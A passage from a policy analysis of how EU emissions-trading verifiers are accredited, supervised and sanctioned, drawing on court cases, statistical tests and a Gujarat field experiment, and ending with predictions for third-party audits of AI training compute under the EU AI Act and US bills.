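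A cheaper way to estimate the number of seriously deficient verifiers would be for competent authorities and accreditation bodies to each list the ones they knew of, without consulting each other. Suppose the authorities named six firms and the accreditation bodies five, with three firms on both lists. The authorities would have found three of the accreditation bodies' five, or 60%. If they had also found 60% of all deficient verifiers, their six would imply a total of ten. If only one firm were on both lists, the same calculation would give 30. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

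The estimate would be too low if both lists favoured the same obvious cases, such as firms with missing paperwork. It would also be rough because the lists would contain so few names. But authorities and accreditation bodies already have most of the information needed to draw up the lists.

The Commission could also use the files behind its existing figures to establish, for every complaint and non-conformity, who raised it, which verifier it concerned, how serious it was, whether the accreditation body upheld it and whether it affected any reported tonnes. Accreditation bodies' surveillance would deserve more confidence if they had found most of the serious faults themselves. If a few persistent authorities had reported most of them, the Commission would have good reason to suspect that faults by many verifiers elsewhere were going unnoticed. It could publish this information without naming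 the firms.

### The case for corrective action

Accreditation bodies may impose few sanctions because few are needed. If a verifier's auditors keep forgetting to document how they chose their samples, the sensible response is to make the firm change its procedure and check the following year that it has. Suspending the firm would add little once it had fixed the problem. On this view, a healthy system should produce results like 50 non-conformities and one suspension.

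Suspensions also hurt clients. If an accreditation body suspended an average verifier in February, the operators of the roughly 93 installations it verifies would have a few weeks before the reporting deadline to find a replacement with spare capacity and experience with their type of plant. In 2024, Estonia had one domestic installation verifier and three foreign ones, so losing one would be a serious problem there. A rushed verification by a new firm might also be worse than a careful one by a firm under close supervision.

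These are good reasons to prefer correction for ordinary faults, provided the corrections work. "Resolved" is weak evidence of that if the accreditation body only read the verifier's reply. One could check by comparing new non-conformities with old ones. Finland's return, for example, lists 20 old non-conformities as closed and 17 new ones. The corrections may have worked if the new ones involve different firms or different faults, but if the same firms are repeating the same faults, the verifiers are treating corrective action as paperwork, as some operators did with their verifiers' repeated findings in Phase II.

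Corrective action also does little to deter a verifier that deliberately skips checks to save money, because the firm has to resume them only if someone notices, and it keeps what it saved in the years before. If the chance of a sanction is one in ten each year, the sanction has to cost the firm more than ten times its yearly savings to make honest work the better choice. Losing all its ETS business might cost that much, but losing a sector in which it had two clients would not.

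Correcting a verifier's mistake or sanctioning the verifier does not fix the emissions reports it has already approved. This hardly matters if the mistake was a missing signature, but if the verifier accepted biomass claims without proof, the old reports are the most serious part of the problem. Requiring authorities to recheck a sample of them after every serious non-conformity would be an obvious improvement.

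### The new rules for carbon border verifiers

In the CBAM regulation, which has applied since 1 January 2026, the Commission kept the five-year limit on accreditation and the yearly surveillance but changed how information is shared. The ETS rules rely heavily on accreditation bodies writing to authorities abroad, whereas the CBAM rules send much of the information through a shared database, the CBAM registry. In the table, the "home authority" is the competent authority in the accreditation body's own country.

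| Information | Sent by | Sent to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned verifications | Verifier | Its accreditation body | By 15 November |
| Work programme for the next year | Accreditation body | Home authority, which shares it through the registry | By 31 December |
| Management report, including complaints and the action taken | Accreditation body | Home authority, which shares it through the registry | By 31 July |
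| New accreditations, sanctions and successful appeals | Accreditation body | Home authority, which updates the registry | Without delay |
| Results of a review of the verifier's work | Reviewing authority or Commission | Other authorities, through the registry | No fixed date |
| The same results, and complaints | Home authority | Accreditation body | At least yearly |
| Complaint about a verifier accredited abroad | Authority that received it | Accreditation body abroad | No fixed date |

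This should fix one weakness that the consultants found in 2014, when countries that relied on foreign verifiers received no work programmes. An accreditation body must now send its programme to one authority, in English and on a Commission template, and every other authority can find it in the registry. The European Commission can also complain about verifiers and share what it finds when it reviews importers' declarations. Someone could now compare one firm's errors across five countries. The registry will help only if authorities examine the verifiers' work and enter what they find, which many ETS authorities apparently do not do.

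Other changes make supervision harder. Many of the installations are outside the EU, so watching a verifier at work can require a long trip. The yearly assessment of the verifier's office may take place by video link. A verifier based outside the EU may apply to any accreditation body that offers CBAM accreditation, while one based in the EU must normally use the body in its own country. The Commission wanted to increase the number of verifiers and reduce their costs. But a verifier that can choose its accreditation body may choose a lenient one, just as an operator may choose a lenient verifier.

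The safeguard against lenient accreditation bodies is peer evaluation, in which the bodies assess one another. A body that fails must stop all CBAM accreditation work until it passes, which is a stronger sanction than any in the rules for complaints. However, bodies that have already passed peer evaluation under the AVR are automatically exempt for up to four years, so any weakness in how they supervise ETS verifiers could carry over to CBAM unnoticed.

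Many firms will work under both the ETS and CBAM, because ETS verifiers can apply to extend their accreditation to the matching CBAM sectors. Under the article on sanctions, suspension from ETS work is not automatically grounds for suspension from CBAM work. An accreditation body that suspended a firm for poor work at European steel plants would have to decide separately whether the firm could still check steel plants in Turkey or India. The body can open an extraordinary assessment to find out, but it is not required to.

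CBAM verifiers have barely started work. The European Commission (2026) published its guidance for them and their accreditation bodies on 24 August. Verifiers could get access to the registry from 1 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026). The German accreditation body accredited one large firm, TÜV SÜD Industrie Service, only on 18 November, as Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026) reports.

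Importers can use the EU's default values for the emissions in their goods and avoid verification. They will mostly want verified figures when these are lower than the defaults, which gives them and their suppliers a reason to prefer an undemanding verifier. Verifiers have until September 2027 to finish checking the 2026 figures, so a year without sanctions before then would be almost no evidence about the quality of their work.

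## Court cases, academic studies and a field experiment on auditors

Court judgments can describe a single error in detail, which the yearly statistics on verifiers never do. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a verifier had approved a German emissions report that left out 2,673 tonnes of CO2. Economists and lawyers have also studied how countries enforce the ETS. A field experiment in India tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay their own auditors and measured the auditors' errors directly, although in a very different system from the ETS.

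### The sugar refinery's missing tonnes

Nordzucker, a sugar producer, used part of the output of its refinery's steam generator to dry sugar beet pulp, which it sold as animal feed. For 2005, the first year of the ETS, the company reported 40,288 tonnes of CO2 from the generator and left out the 2,673 tonnes that came from drying the pulp. A verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered allowances for the reported total on time.

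After the deadline, the German emissions trading authority found irregularities in how the company had attributed its fuel to different uses. Nordzucker corrected the report and surrendered the missing allowances in April 2007. That December, the authority fined it €106,920, at the fixed Phase I rate of €40 for each missing tonne.

The omission came to 6.6% of the reported figure. If the generator was the refinery's only source of emissions, that would be a material misstatement under today's 5% threshold. The dispute was about which emissions counted, not how they were measured. In 2004, the environment ministry had told the sugar industry's association that drying facilities were outside the ETS, but that boilerhouses attached to sugar plants were in principle inside it. A boiler that dried pulp did not clearly fit either category. The judges did not examine the verification. The verifier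 may have overlooked the fuel, or seen it and accepted the company's interpretation.

Officials found the error by rechecking a report that had already passed verification. An error like this reaches a court only if an authority finds it and fines the operator, and the operator then sues. Court judgments therefore can't show how common such errors are.

### What a verifier's approval is worth in court

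Two courts in Berlin sided with Nordzucker, and the authority appealed to Germany's Federal Administrative Court. That court thought the fixed penalty was disproportionate, because avoiding every error in a verified report is considerably harder than meeting a deadline. It asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the penalty applied.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2015, about nine years after the verifier had approved the report, that the automatic fine did not apply. The ETS Directive requires operators to surrender allowances equal to their verified emissions, and Nordzucker had done so. An operator may rely on the verifier's approval. Authorities may check further, but an operator acting in good faith can't predict the results, so an automatic fine would be disproportionate.

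The German government had argued that operators would then escape punishment whenever a verifier missed an irregularity. The judges disagreed, because the directive also requires countries to set their own penalties for other breaches, including incorrect reports. An authority setting such a penalty must consider whether the operator acted in good faith or fraudulently.

The result looks odd given an earlier decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) had ruled that an operator must pay the fixed penalty if it surrenders its allowances late, even if it held enough of them at the deadline, and that national courts cannot reduce the amount. A company that reports every tonne but misses the deadline therefore pays the full rate, while a company that surrenders too few allowances because its verified report was too low does not have to pay that rate.

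At the later rate of €100 a tonne, Nordzucker would have paid a fixed penalty of €267,300 for its omission. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2023) found that under national rules, the maximum fine for misreporting ranged across countries from nothing to €15 million, and the maximum prison sentence from nothing to ten years.

The ruling is fair to an operator that made an honest mistake, but it slightly weakens the operator's reason to hire a careful verifier. If operators had to pay the fixed penalty for every error found later, a verifier that caught the error first would save them money. After the ruling, a satisfactory opinion from a careless verifier protects the operator from the fixed penalty just as well as one from a careful verifier, and may cost less. National penalties could restore the incentive to hire a careful verifier, but only where they are substantial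 and authorities make their own checks. The judges noted that verification was the only control of reported emissions that the directive itself provided for.

The carbon market's best-known crimes concerned trading and didn't require false emissions reports, so they provide little evidence about verifiers. Calel and colleagues cite estimates that tax fraud involving allowances cost European taxpayers €5 billion to €10 billion, and describe how hackers stole more than 3 million allowances from national registries.

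Their account of carbon offsets is closer to the subject. From 2008, operators could replace some of their allowances with credits from emission-cutting projects abroad. Third-party auditors had to vet these credits, but several did not do so properly, and many applications included emission cuts that had not happened. The auditors worked under United Nations rules and had to judge what emissions would have been without the project, which is much harder to check than a gas bill. Their failures show that auditors can approve false carbon claims, but they are not evidence that ETS verifiers do so.

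### What researchers learned about enforcement

Legal scholars have paid more attention to the rules for verifiers than to how authorities respond when an operator breaks the law. Fleurke and Verschuuren (2016) tried to correct this in *Enforcing the European emissions trading system within the EU member states*. They concluded that administrative and criminal enforcement by national authorities was "not overall effective", and called for authorities to align their practices. A related 2015 article, *Enforcement of the EU ETS in the Member States*, covered Germany, Greece, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and the UK, using existing evaluations and interviews with people involved in compliance.

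Weak enforcement makes verification more important, because an operator that expects no punishment has less reason to report accurately without pressure from a verifier. But we cannot infer from weak enforcement how well verifiers do their work.

Calel and colleagues studied all 31 participating countries from 2005 to 2020 and found what economists call Harrington's paradox, in which most companies comply even though regulators rarely punish those that don't. An average of 1.2% of installations were listed as non-compliant in official records each year, excluding the chaotic first year. The researchers applied the legal definition to public data and found a rate of 4%. They estimated that operators owed at least €13 billion in fines for missing allowances, but could confirm only €2.1 billion. The true gap may be smaller, because some cases were still in court, some countries did not publish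 their fines, and some companies went bankrupt.

The likelihood and size of fines explained only 12% of the variation in non-compliance. *Policing carbon markets* (2025), the version in the journal *Climate Policy*, still treats the paradox as unresolved. Verification may keep operators honest, or compliance may have been easy because there were more than enough allowances to cover operators' total emissions. These rates, like the Commission's 99% figure, rest on the assumption that verified emissions are correct.

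Calel and colleagues also interviewed 11 national regulators, many of whom preferred helping a company comply to fighting it in court. In France, the law gave operators a warning and an extra month before any penalty, and in one case a regional judicial authority refused to enforce a fine that the regulator had tried to impose.

One regulator explained that if a company surrendered allowances a year late because of a disagreement over reporting, "we cannot hold them responsible for that, and we consider them as compliant". Nordzucker's case fits this description. A country that treats such cases as compliant leaves out of its non-compliance figures some of the errors that would be evidence against verifiers.

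### Looking for manipulation in the numbers

Without a second measurement of emissions, researchers can look for patterns that honest figures would be unlikely to produce. Calel and colleagues used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers in many datasets should begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly, and financial auditors have long used the law to find suspicious accounts.

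Reported emissions follow Benford's law closely. For instance, 29.5% of the figures begin with 1. The average gap between the observed and expected shares is 0.13 percentage points. The gap was 0.4 points for installations that had too few allowances to cover their emissions and 0.2 points for those with a surplus. Calel and colleagues consider this difference meaningful and suggest that departures from the law could help to detect hidden non-compliance.

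The difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The chi-squared statistic for departure from Benford's law was 11.4 for installations short of allowances. With nine possible first digits, honest data that followed the law would produce a value at least that high about 18% of the time. Installations short of allowances may also differ in size or industry from the others, and this alone could change their first digits.

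A second comparison is between emissions figures from before and after the start of Phase II in 2008, when the fixed penalty rose from €40 to €100 and allowances became scarcer. An operator short of allowances could avoid the penalty by understating its emissions. Departures from Benford's law rose slightly among installations emitting less than 50,000 tonnes a year, which are allowed to use less precise methods, and fell among larger ones. This is consistent with some small operators switching from open to hidden non-compliance. However, the ETS also took in more installations in 2008, and the chi-squared statistic grows with the number of figures even if operators report no less honestly.

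More basically, the test couldn't detect if every operator in Europe reported 10% too little. Benford's law holds equally well in tonnes, pounds or any other unit, and cutting every figure by 10% is arithmetically the same as changing the unit. The test might catch operators that make up their totals, but it would probably miss a paper mill that leaves out its second boiler, or a weighbridge that reads low. It also can't identify which operators misreported.

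A comparison with fuel suppliers' sales could reveal a uniform understatement. Chimney measurements could too, but few installations take them continuously. Where they do, the operator already bases its report on those measurements, so an outside check would need its own instrument or at least its own calibration.

### Does it matter who appoints the verifier?

Some national authorities could appoint verifiers instead of leaving the choice to operators. Calel and colleagues used this variation to test whether appointment made reports more truthful. They subtracted each installation's free allowances from its verified emissions and looked at how many installations fell just below zero. An operator just below zero doesn't have to buy allowances, so a cluster there could mean that operators had under-reported their emissions.

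If appointment of verifiers by the authority prevented trimming, authorities with this power should receive fewer reports just below zero. They received slightly more, although the difference was small enough to be chance. The result was similar for authorities that trained and supervised verifiers. Only site inspections by the authority were associated with a statistically significant decrease. Three independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect, and Calel and colleagues warn against making much of this one.

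This null result is weak evidence that appointment is irrelevant, because the test checks for cheating near the point where emissions equal free allowances, and ETS operators have little special reason to cheat there. Suppose the paper mill has 90,000 free allowances and emits 100,000 tonnes. If it hides 2,000 tonnes, it saves the price of 2,000 allowances, even though its reported emissions are still far above its free allocation. If it emitted 80,000 tonnes instead, hiding 2,000 would let it sell 2,000 more allowances. Since a hidden tonne is worth the same in both cases, cheating should be spread across all installations rather than bunched near that point.

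The data on authorities' powers are also rough. Calel and colleagues count seven authorities that could appoint verifiers, or 23% of 31 countries, but they also state that authorities had this power in 35% of the country-years studied. Missing data might explain the difference. Calel and colleagues also write that every authority had the right to inspect, yet they describe their inspection test as comparing authorities with and without that power. In addition, a power to appoint verifiers has no effect if the authority never uses it.

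### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire environmental auditors since 1996. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms for some of these auditors, then measured the pollution again themselves.

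The existing system had several safeguards. An audit team had to have four qualified members, get a new certificate every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. This limit was stricter than the EU's, under which only the lead auditor has to be replaced after five years. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

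Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

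- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

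Late in the experiment, the researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with measured pollution in both groups. In the table, particulates are dust and soot from boiler chimneys. The figures for all pollutants combine the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: repeat | New rules: auditor | New rules: repeat |
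|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants at 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of particulate readings as within the limit, but repeat measurements found that only 41% were. Auditors most often reported a figure just below the limit, which made the plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

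The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining excess of particulate readings just below the limit shows that some continued. Duflo and colleagues also found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. Because the same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result.

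The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the other group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few very high readings in the other group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

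The experiment can't establish which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants received them all together. The bonus for accuracy probably had its own effect, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began in the second year, but no comparison group received the other three changes without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an assigned auditor if the regulator never repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business if plants choose them, even when the regulator does repeat readings.

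This helps to reconcile the Indian result with the European one. As far as Calel and colleagues describe, the European authorities that could appoint verifiers did not repeat the verifiers' work or pay them for accuracy. The power to appoint verifiers could therefore have been ineffective in Europe even though the whole package was very effective in Gujarat.

### How different Europe is

European verifiers work under much closer supervision than auditors in Gujarat did. The Gujarat regulator certified auditors but did little to oversee their work, and its reviews of their reports were mostly perfunctory because it considered the reports useless. In Europe, the accreditation body would be much more likely to discover during its yearly surveillance that an auditor had never visited a site.

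European verifiers also do different work from the auditors in Gujarat, who produced the pollution readings themselves. A made-up reading left little trace once the smoke or wastewater had gone. A European verifier checks a year's total that the operator has calculated, usually from fuel use. Some kinds of fabrication are harder in Europe because invoices and meter records may contradict a false total years later. A repeat check would also be fairer, because a second verifier could examine the same year's emissions, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured a different day's pollution.

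Enforcement is harder to compare. Gujarat's regulator made little use of audit reports, but it punished plants based on its own inspections, and about 10% of the plants in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. European authorities punish less often, but every reported tonne has a price. At the average 2024 auction price of about €65, a mill that hides 5,000 tonnes saves about €325,000, which gives it a strong motive to look for a lenient verifier.

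European operators do choose and pay their own verifiers, which is the arrangement the experiment changed. There are also signs of the same price pressure in Europe, where six verifiers told the Commission's consultants in 2014 that they could not charge for extra time. The Italian operator changed its verifier after three years of findings, which Gujarat's new rules would have prevented. The experiment makes it more plausible that such incentives affect European verifiers, but the 29% false-reporting rate in Gujarat cannot be used to estimate the rate in Europe.

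A similar experiment would be possible in Europe, but its size would depend on how good verification already is. If 3% of verified reports contained a material error and new rules halved that rate, researchers would need to repeat about 1,500 verifications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The total of 3,000 would be more than a third of all installations. Detecting a fall from 29% to 5%, as in Gujarat, would take only about 35 in each group. A sensible first step would be to repeat 100 randomly chosen verifications under the existing rules. If the second verifiers were reliable and found no material errors, the true rate would very probably be below 3%, and a full experiment might not be worth the money.

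## What the record predicts for accredited audits of AI training compute

Neither the EU nor the United States has a counterpart to the ETS verifier for training compute. Developers estimate their own compute, and laws use the figure mainly to decide which models face extra safety duties. But several governments have begun to write rules for auditors of AI more generally, and under some of these rules the developer would choose and pay the auditor, as operators do in the ETS. The ETS record therefore supports some predictions about how compute audits would work if a legislature required them.

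### Rules, pledges and bills in late 2026

The EU has the clearest rule about compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer may contest this. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on training compute. Developers may estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

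The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the office's full enforcement powers date from August 2026. No accredited firm checks the compute figure before the office sees it.

In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the published commitments don't mention compute.

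Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

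California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

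At the federal level there is only a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction in July. The bill would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and license auditors for the largest developers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Subject of the audit |
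|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No accredited audit of compute |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Model safety |
| Illinois act | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, criteria due by 2028 and register by 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer's safety framework |

None of these audits is specifically about the compute figure, but an auditor could examine it because it helps determine whether some of the rules apply.

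### A training run on either side of the line

Hardware-based estimates multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × running time × utilisation

A chip's utilisation is its average speed as a share of its peak speed. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, they would perform 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 38.6% utilisation, so it would be above the threshold at 40% (1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and below it at 38% (0.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

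A developer can therefore report a figure below the threshold by picking the lower of two defensible estimates of utilisation, without hiding any chips or training time. The Commission's 30% margin is too wide to settle such a case, because a reported 0.98 × 10²⁵ could stand for anything from 0.69 to 1.28 × 10²⁵. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the estimate met the guidelines without knowing which side of the threshold the run was on.

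The architecture-based method does not require an estimate of utilisation. For language models, a common formula multiplies the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gives an auditor a useful second figure, but the two methods may count different things. Chips often repeat operations to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a data centre declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, a run that comes to 0.8 × 10²⁵ by the formula would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ by a count of the chips' operations.

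That difference, like Nordzucker's dispute over drying beet pulp, is about what counts, so more careful checking can't resolve it. A compute regime would need to settle such questions in its rules before it could fairly blame an auditor for getting them wrong.

The incentive to cheat also differs from that in the ETS, where every hidden tonne saves the price of one allowance. A developer at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gains nothing by hiding 5% of its training compute, but a developer at 1.04 × 10²⁵ could escape a set of duties by doing so. Auditors should therefore judge an error by whether it could move the model across the 10²⁵ threshold. The AVR already has suitable wording, under which an error of any size is material if it could change how the authority treats the report.

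Cheating is easier to look for when the incentive to cheat is concentrated at one point. The European test for suspicious clusters of emissions reports was weak because operators gained nothing special at the point it examined, whereas developers do benefit from being just below 10²⁵. If developers spread their runs evenly on a logarithmic scale, about as many should fall between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ as between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10²⁵. Of 20 runs in these two bands, the probability that at least 17 would fall in the lower one by chance is about 0.1%. Such a cluster would not prove misreporting, however, because a developer may legally stop training at 0.98 × 10²⁵.

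### Prediction 1: procedure before accuracy

The predictions assume a regime modelled on the ETS, in which a developer must report its compute, hire an accredited auditor to check the figure, and send both its report and the auditor's to a regulator.

Accreditation will probably standardize compute audits long before anyone knows whether they are accurate. The AVR brought clearer definitions and stricter supervision within its first yearly cycle, but more than ten years later there is still no published estimate of how many material errors verifiers miss.

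Audits under SB 813 may start in a similar way. The California agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, but the law does not require the applicant to show that its methods give correct answers. Better records would not ensure accurate audits either. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign records of each training run, including the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the logs (a code that changes if anyone edits them). Such a record would help an auditor a lot by showing whether anyone had altered the logs after signing, but the logs could still have been wrong when they were signed.

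This prediction applies to compute audits if accreditors judge auditors mainly by their files. But accreditors could instead test auditors directly by training a small model, falsifying the record and seeing whether the auditor notices. ETS accreditation bodies lack this option because building a cement plant with known emissions just to test a verifier would be impractical.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The researchers adapted a language model with 7 billion parameters in 100 training steps and planted three faults they had chosen beforehand, two false measurements and one skipped update. A verifier recomputed sampled steps from the sealed record. It accepted the first seven and rejected the next, where the record gave the size of the model's update as zero but recomputation gave about 0.085. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. One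 small run is little evidence about frontier models, and the planted faults did not concern the compute total, but the design could be adapted.

If accreditors published results from blind tests for most compute auditors within three years of the first accreditations, the prediction would be wrong.

### Prediction 2: findings that stay out of the report

Auditors that developers choose and pay will report fewer problems than they find, or search less thoroughly, unless the reporting rules and repeat checks expose this. The ETS evidence for this is suggestive, as some French verifiers left known findings out of the statements that authorities saw. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence about cause, but it changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once.

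SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer pay its auditor but forbid any payment that depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year, which is the more plausible source of pressure on ETS verifiers. AB 1405 goes somewhat further by also barring people from negotiating for or accepting a job with the company they are auditing, according to the bill's digest as reported by CalMatters.

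The prediction applies to AI audits if the developer can replace the auditor freely and the regulator sees only the final opinion. The FRONTIER Act would change the second condition for the largest developers. Their auditors would have to list any failure, deficiency or material weakness they identified, and send the report to the government and the developer at the same time. In the ETS, the report goes through the client. Simultaneous delivery should make it harder for developers to negotiate omissions, but an auditor that wants to keep its client can still avoid checks that are likely to find problems.

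A regulator could test for omissions by comparing 30 randomly chosen audit reports with the auditors' working papers. If none of the 30 left out a serious finding, the true rate of omission would very probably be below 10%. This comparison would not detect problems that the auditors never looked for, so the regulator would also need repeat audits by firms that the developers did not choose. If neither check found problems, the prediction would have been wrong.

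The first check requires working papers with enough detail to review. For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These are reasonable precautions against theft of secrets, but they could leave a later reviewer with very little to compare.

### Prediction 3: regulators that trust the auditor too much

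Regulators are likely to accept audited compute figures with too little checking of their own. ETS authorities relied heavily on verifiers in Phase II, and some still analysed few reports in detail in 2024. The Nordzucker ruling shows that the law can increase this reliance.

The risk is greatest where auditors understand training logs much better than officials do. An official who can't judge an estimate of utilisation has little choice but to accept it. The risk is smaller where officials have few reports to read and the law lets them disagree with the auditor. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. The FRONTIER Act would let a senior Commerce Department official order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings.

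That is a better power than most ETS authorities have used, but having a power is weak evidence that a regulator will use it. In Phase II, authorities had the right to request verifiers' working papers and did not use it. The prediction would be wrong if, in the first three years, a regulator recomputed a quarter of the audited figures or hired someone to do so, but not if it only read all the audit reports.

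### Prediction 4: few sanctions, and little to learn from them

ETS accreditation bodies imposed five sanctions in 2023 and 2024 combined, among about 94 installation verifiers, or about 2.7 sanctions per 100 verifiers a year. If ten firms audited AI training compute and were sanctioned at the same rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of no sanctions in the first five years. An absence of sanctions would be as ambiguous as the low ETS count.

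The pattern should also appear in audits of AI training compute if accreditors prefer correcting faults to suspending auditors, and if they depend on complaints from people who rarely see an auditor's work. A shortage of auditors would strengthen it, because an accreditor that oversees only three firms will hesitate to suspend one, especially if developers need an audit to operate lawfully.

Unlike the ETS, the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This would give auditors a strong reason to write down what they find. But an understated compute figure rarely has such a visible consequence, so a similar rule for compute would need repeat audits to trigger it. The bill would also make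 licensed auditors immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, leaving the loss of their licence as the main threat.

Four or more sanctions among ten auditors in five years would count against the first half of the prediction, because that would happen less than 5% of the time at the ETS rate. The second half, that the number of sanctions is a poor measure of audit quality, would be wrong if blind repeat audits showed that the sanctioned firms were much worse than the rest.

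### Prediction 5: different practice in different places

The share of reports that ETS authorities said they analysed in detail ranged from 5% to 100%, even though they all worked under the same regulation. AI rules are less uniform to begin with. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while the proposed US federal threshold is 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Levi and colleagues describe the US state laws as a patchwork.

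Divergence depends on several authorities each interpreting the rules. Audits of AI training compute should diverge less within the EU than emissions checks do under the ETS, because the AI Office supervises these models centrally while more than 30 countries run their own emissions checks. Audits should diverge more between the EU and the United States, and also among American states if Congress doesn't replace the state laws.

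This is the easiest of the five predictions to test. Regulators could give the same anonymised training records to auditors in several jurisdictions and compare the totals. If most auditors counted the same operations and their totals were within 5% of one another, the prediction would be wrong about measurement, though regulators might still use the figures differently.

### A handful of developers

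Verifying every ETS report a second time would be very expensive, but AI developers would file far fewer compute reports. If ten developers each reported three training runs a year, a second auditor could check all 30. This is the best reason to think compute audits could avoid the ETS's largest gap in evidence.

With so few reports, however, a yearly error rate would be nearly meaningless. If each of the 30 reports had a 3% chance of containing a material error, about 40% of years would have no material errors. Regulators would learn more from a careful account of each error: what the developer reported, what the second auditor found, and why the first one missed it.

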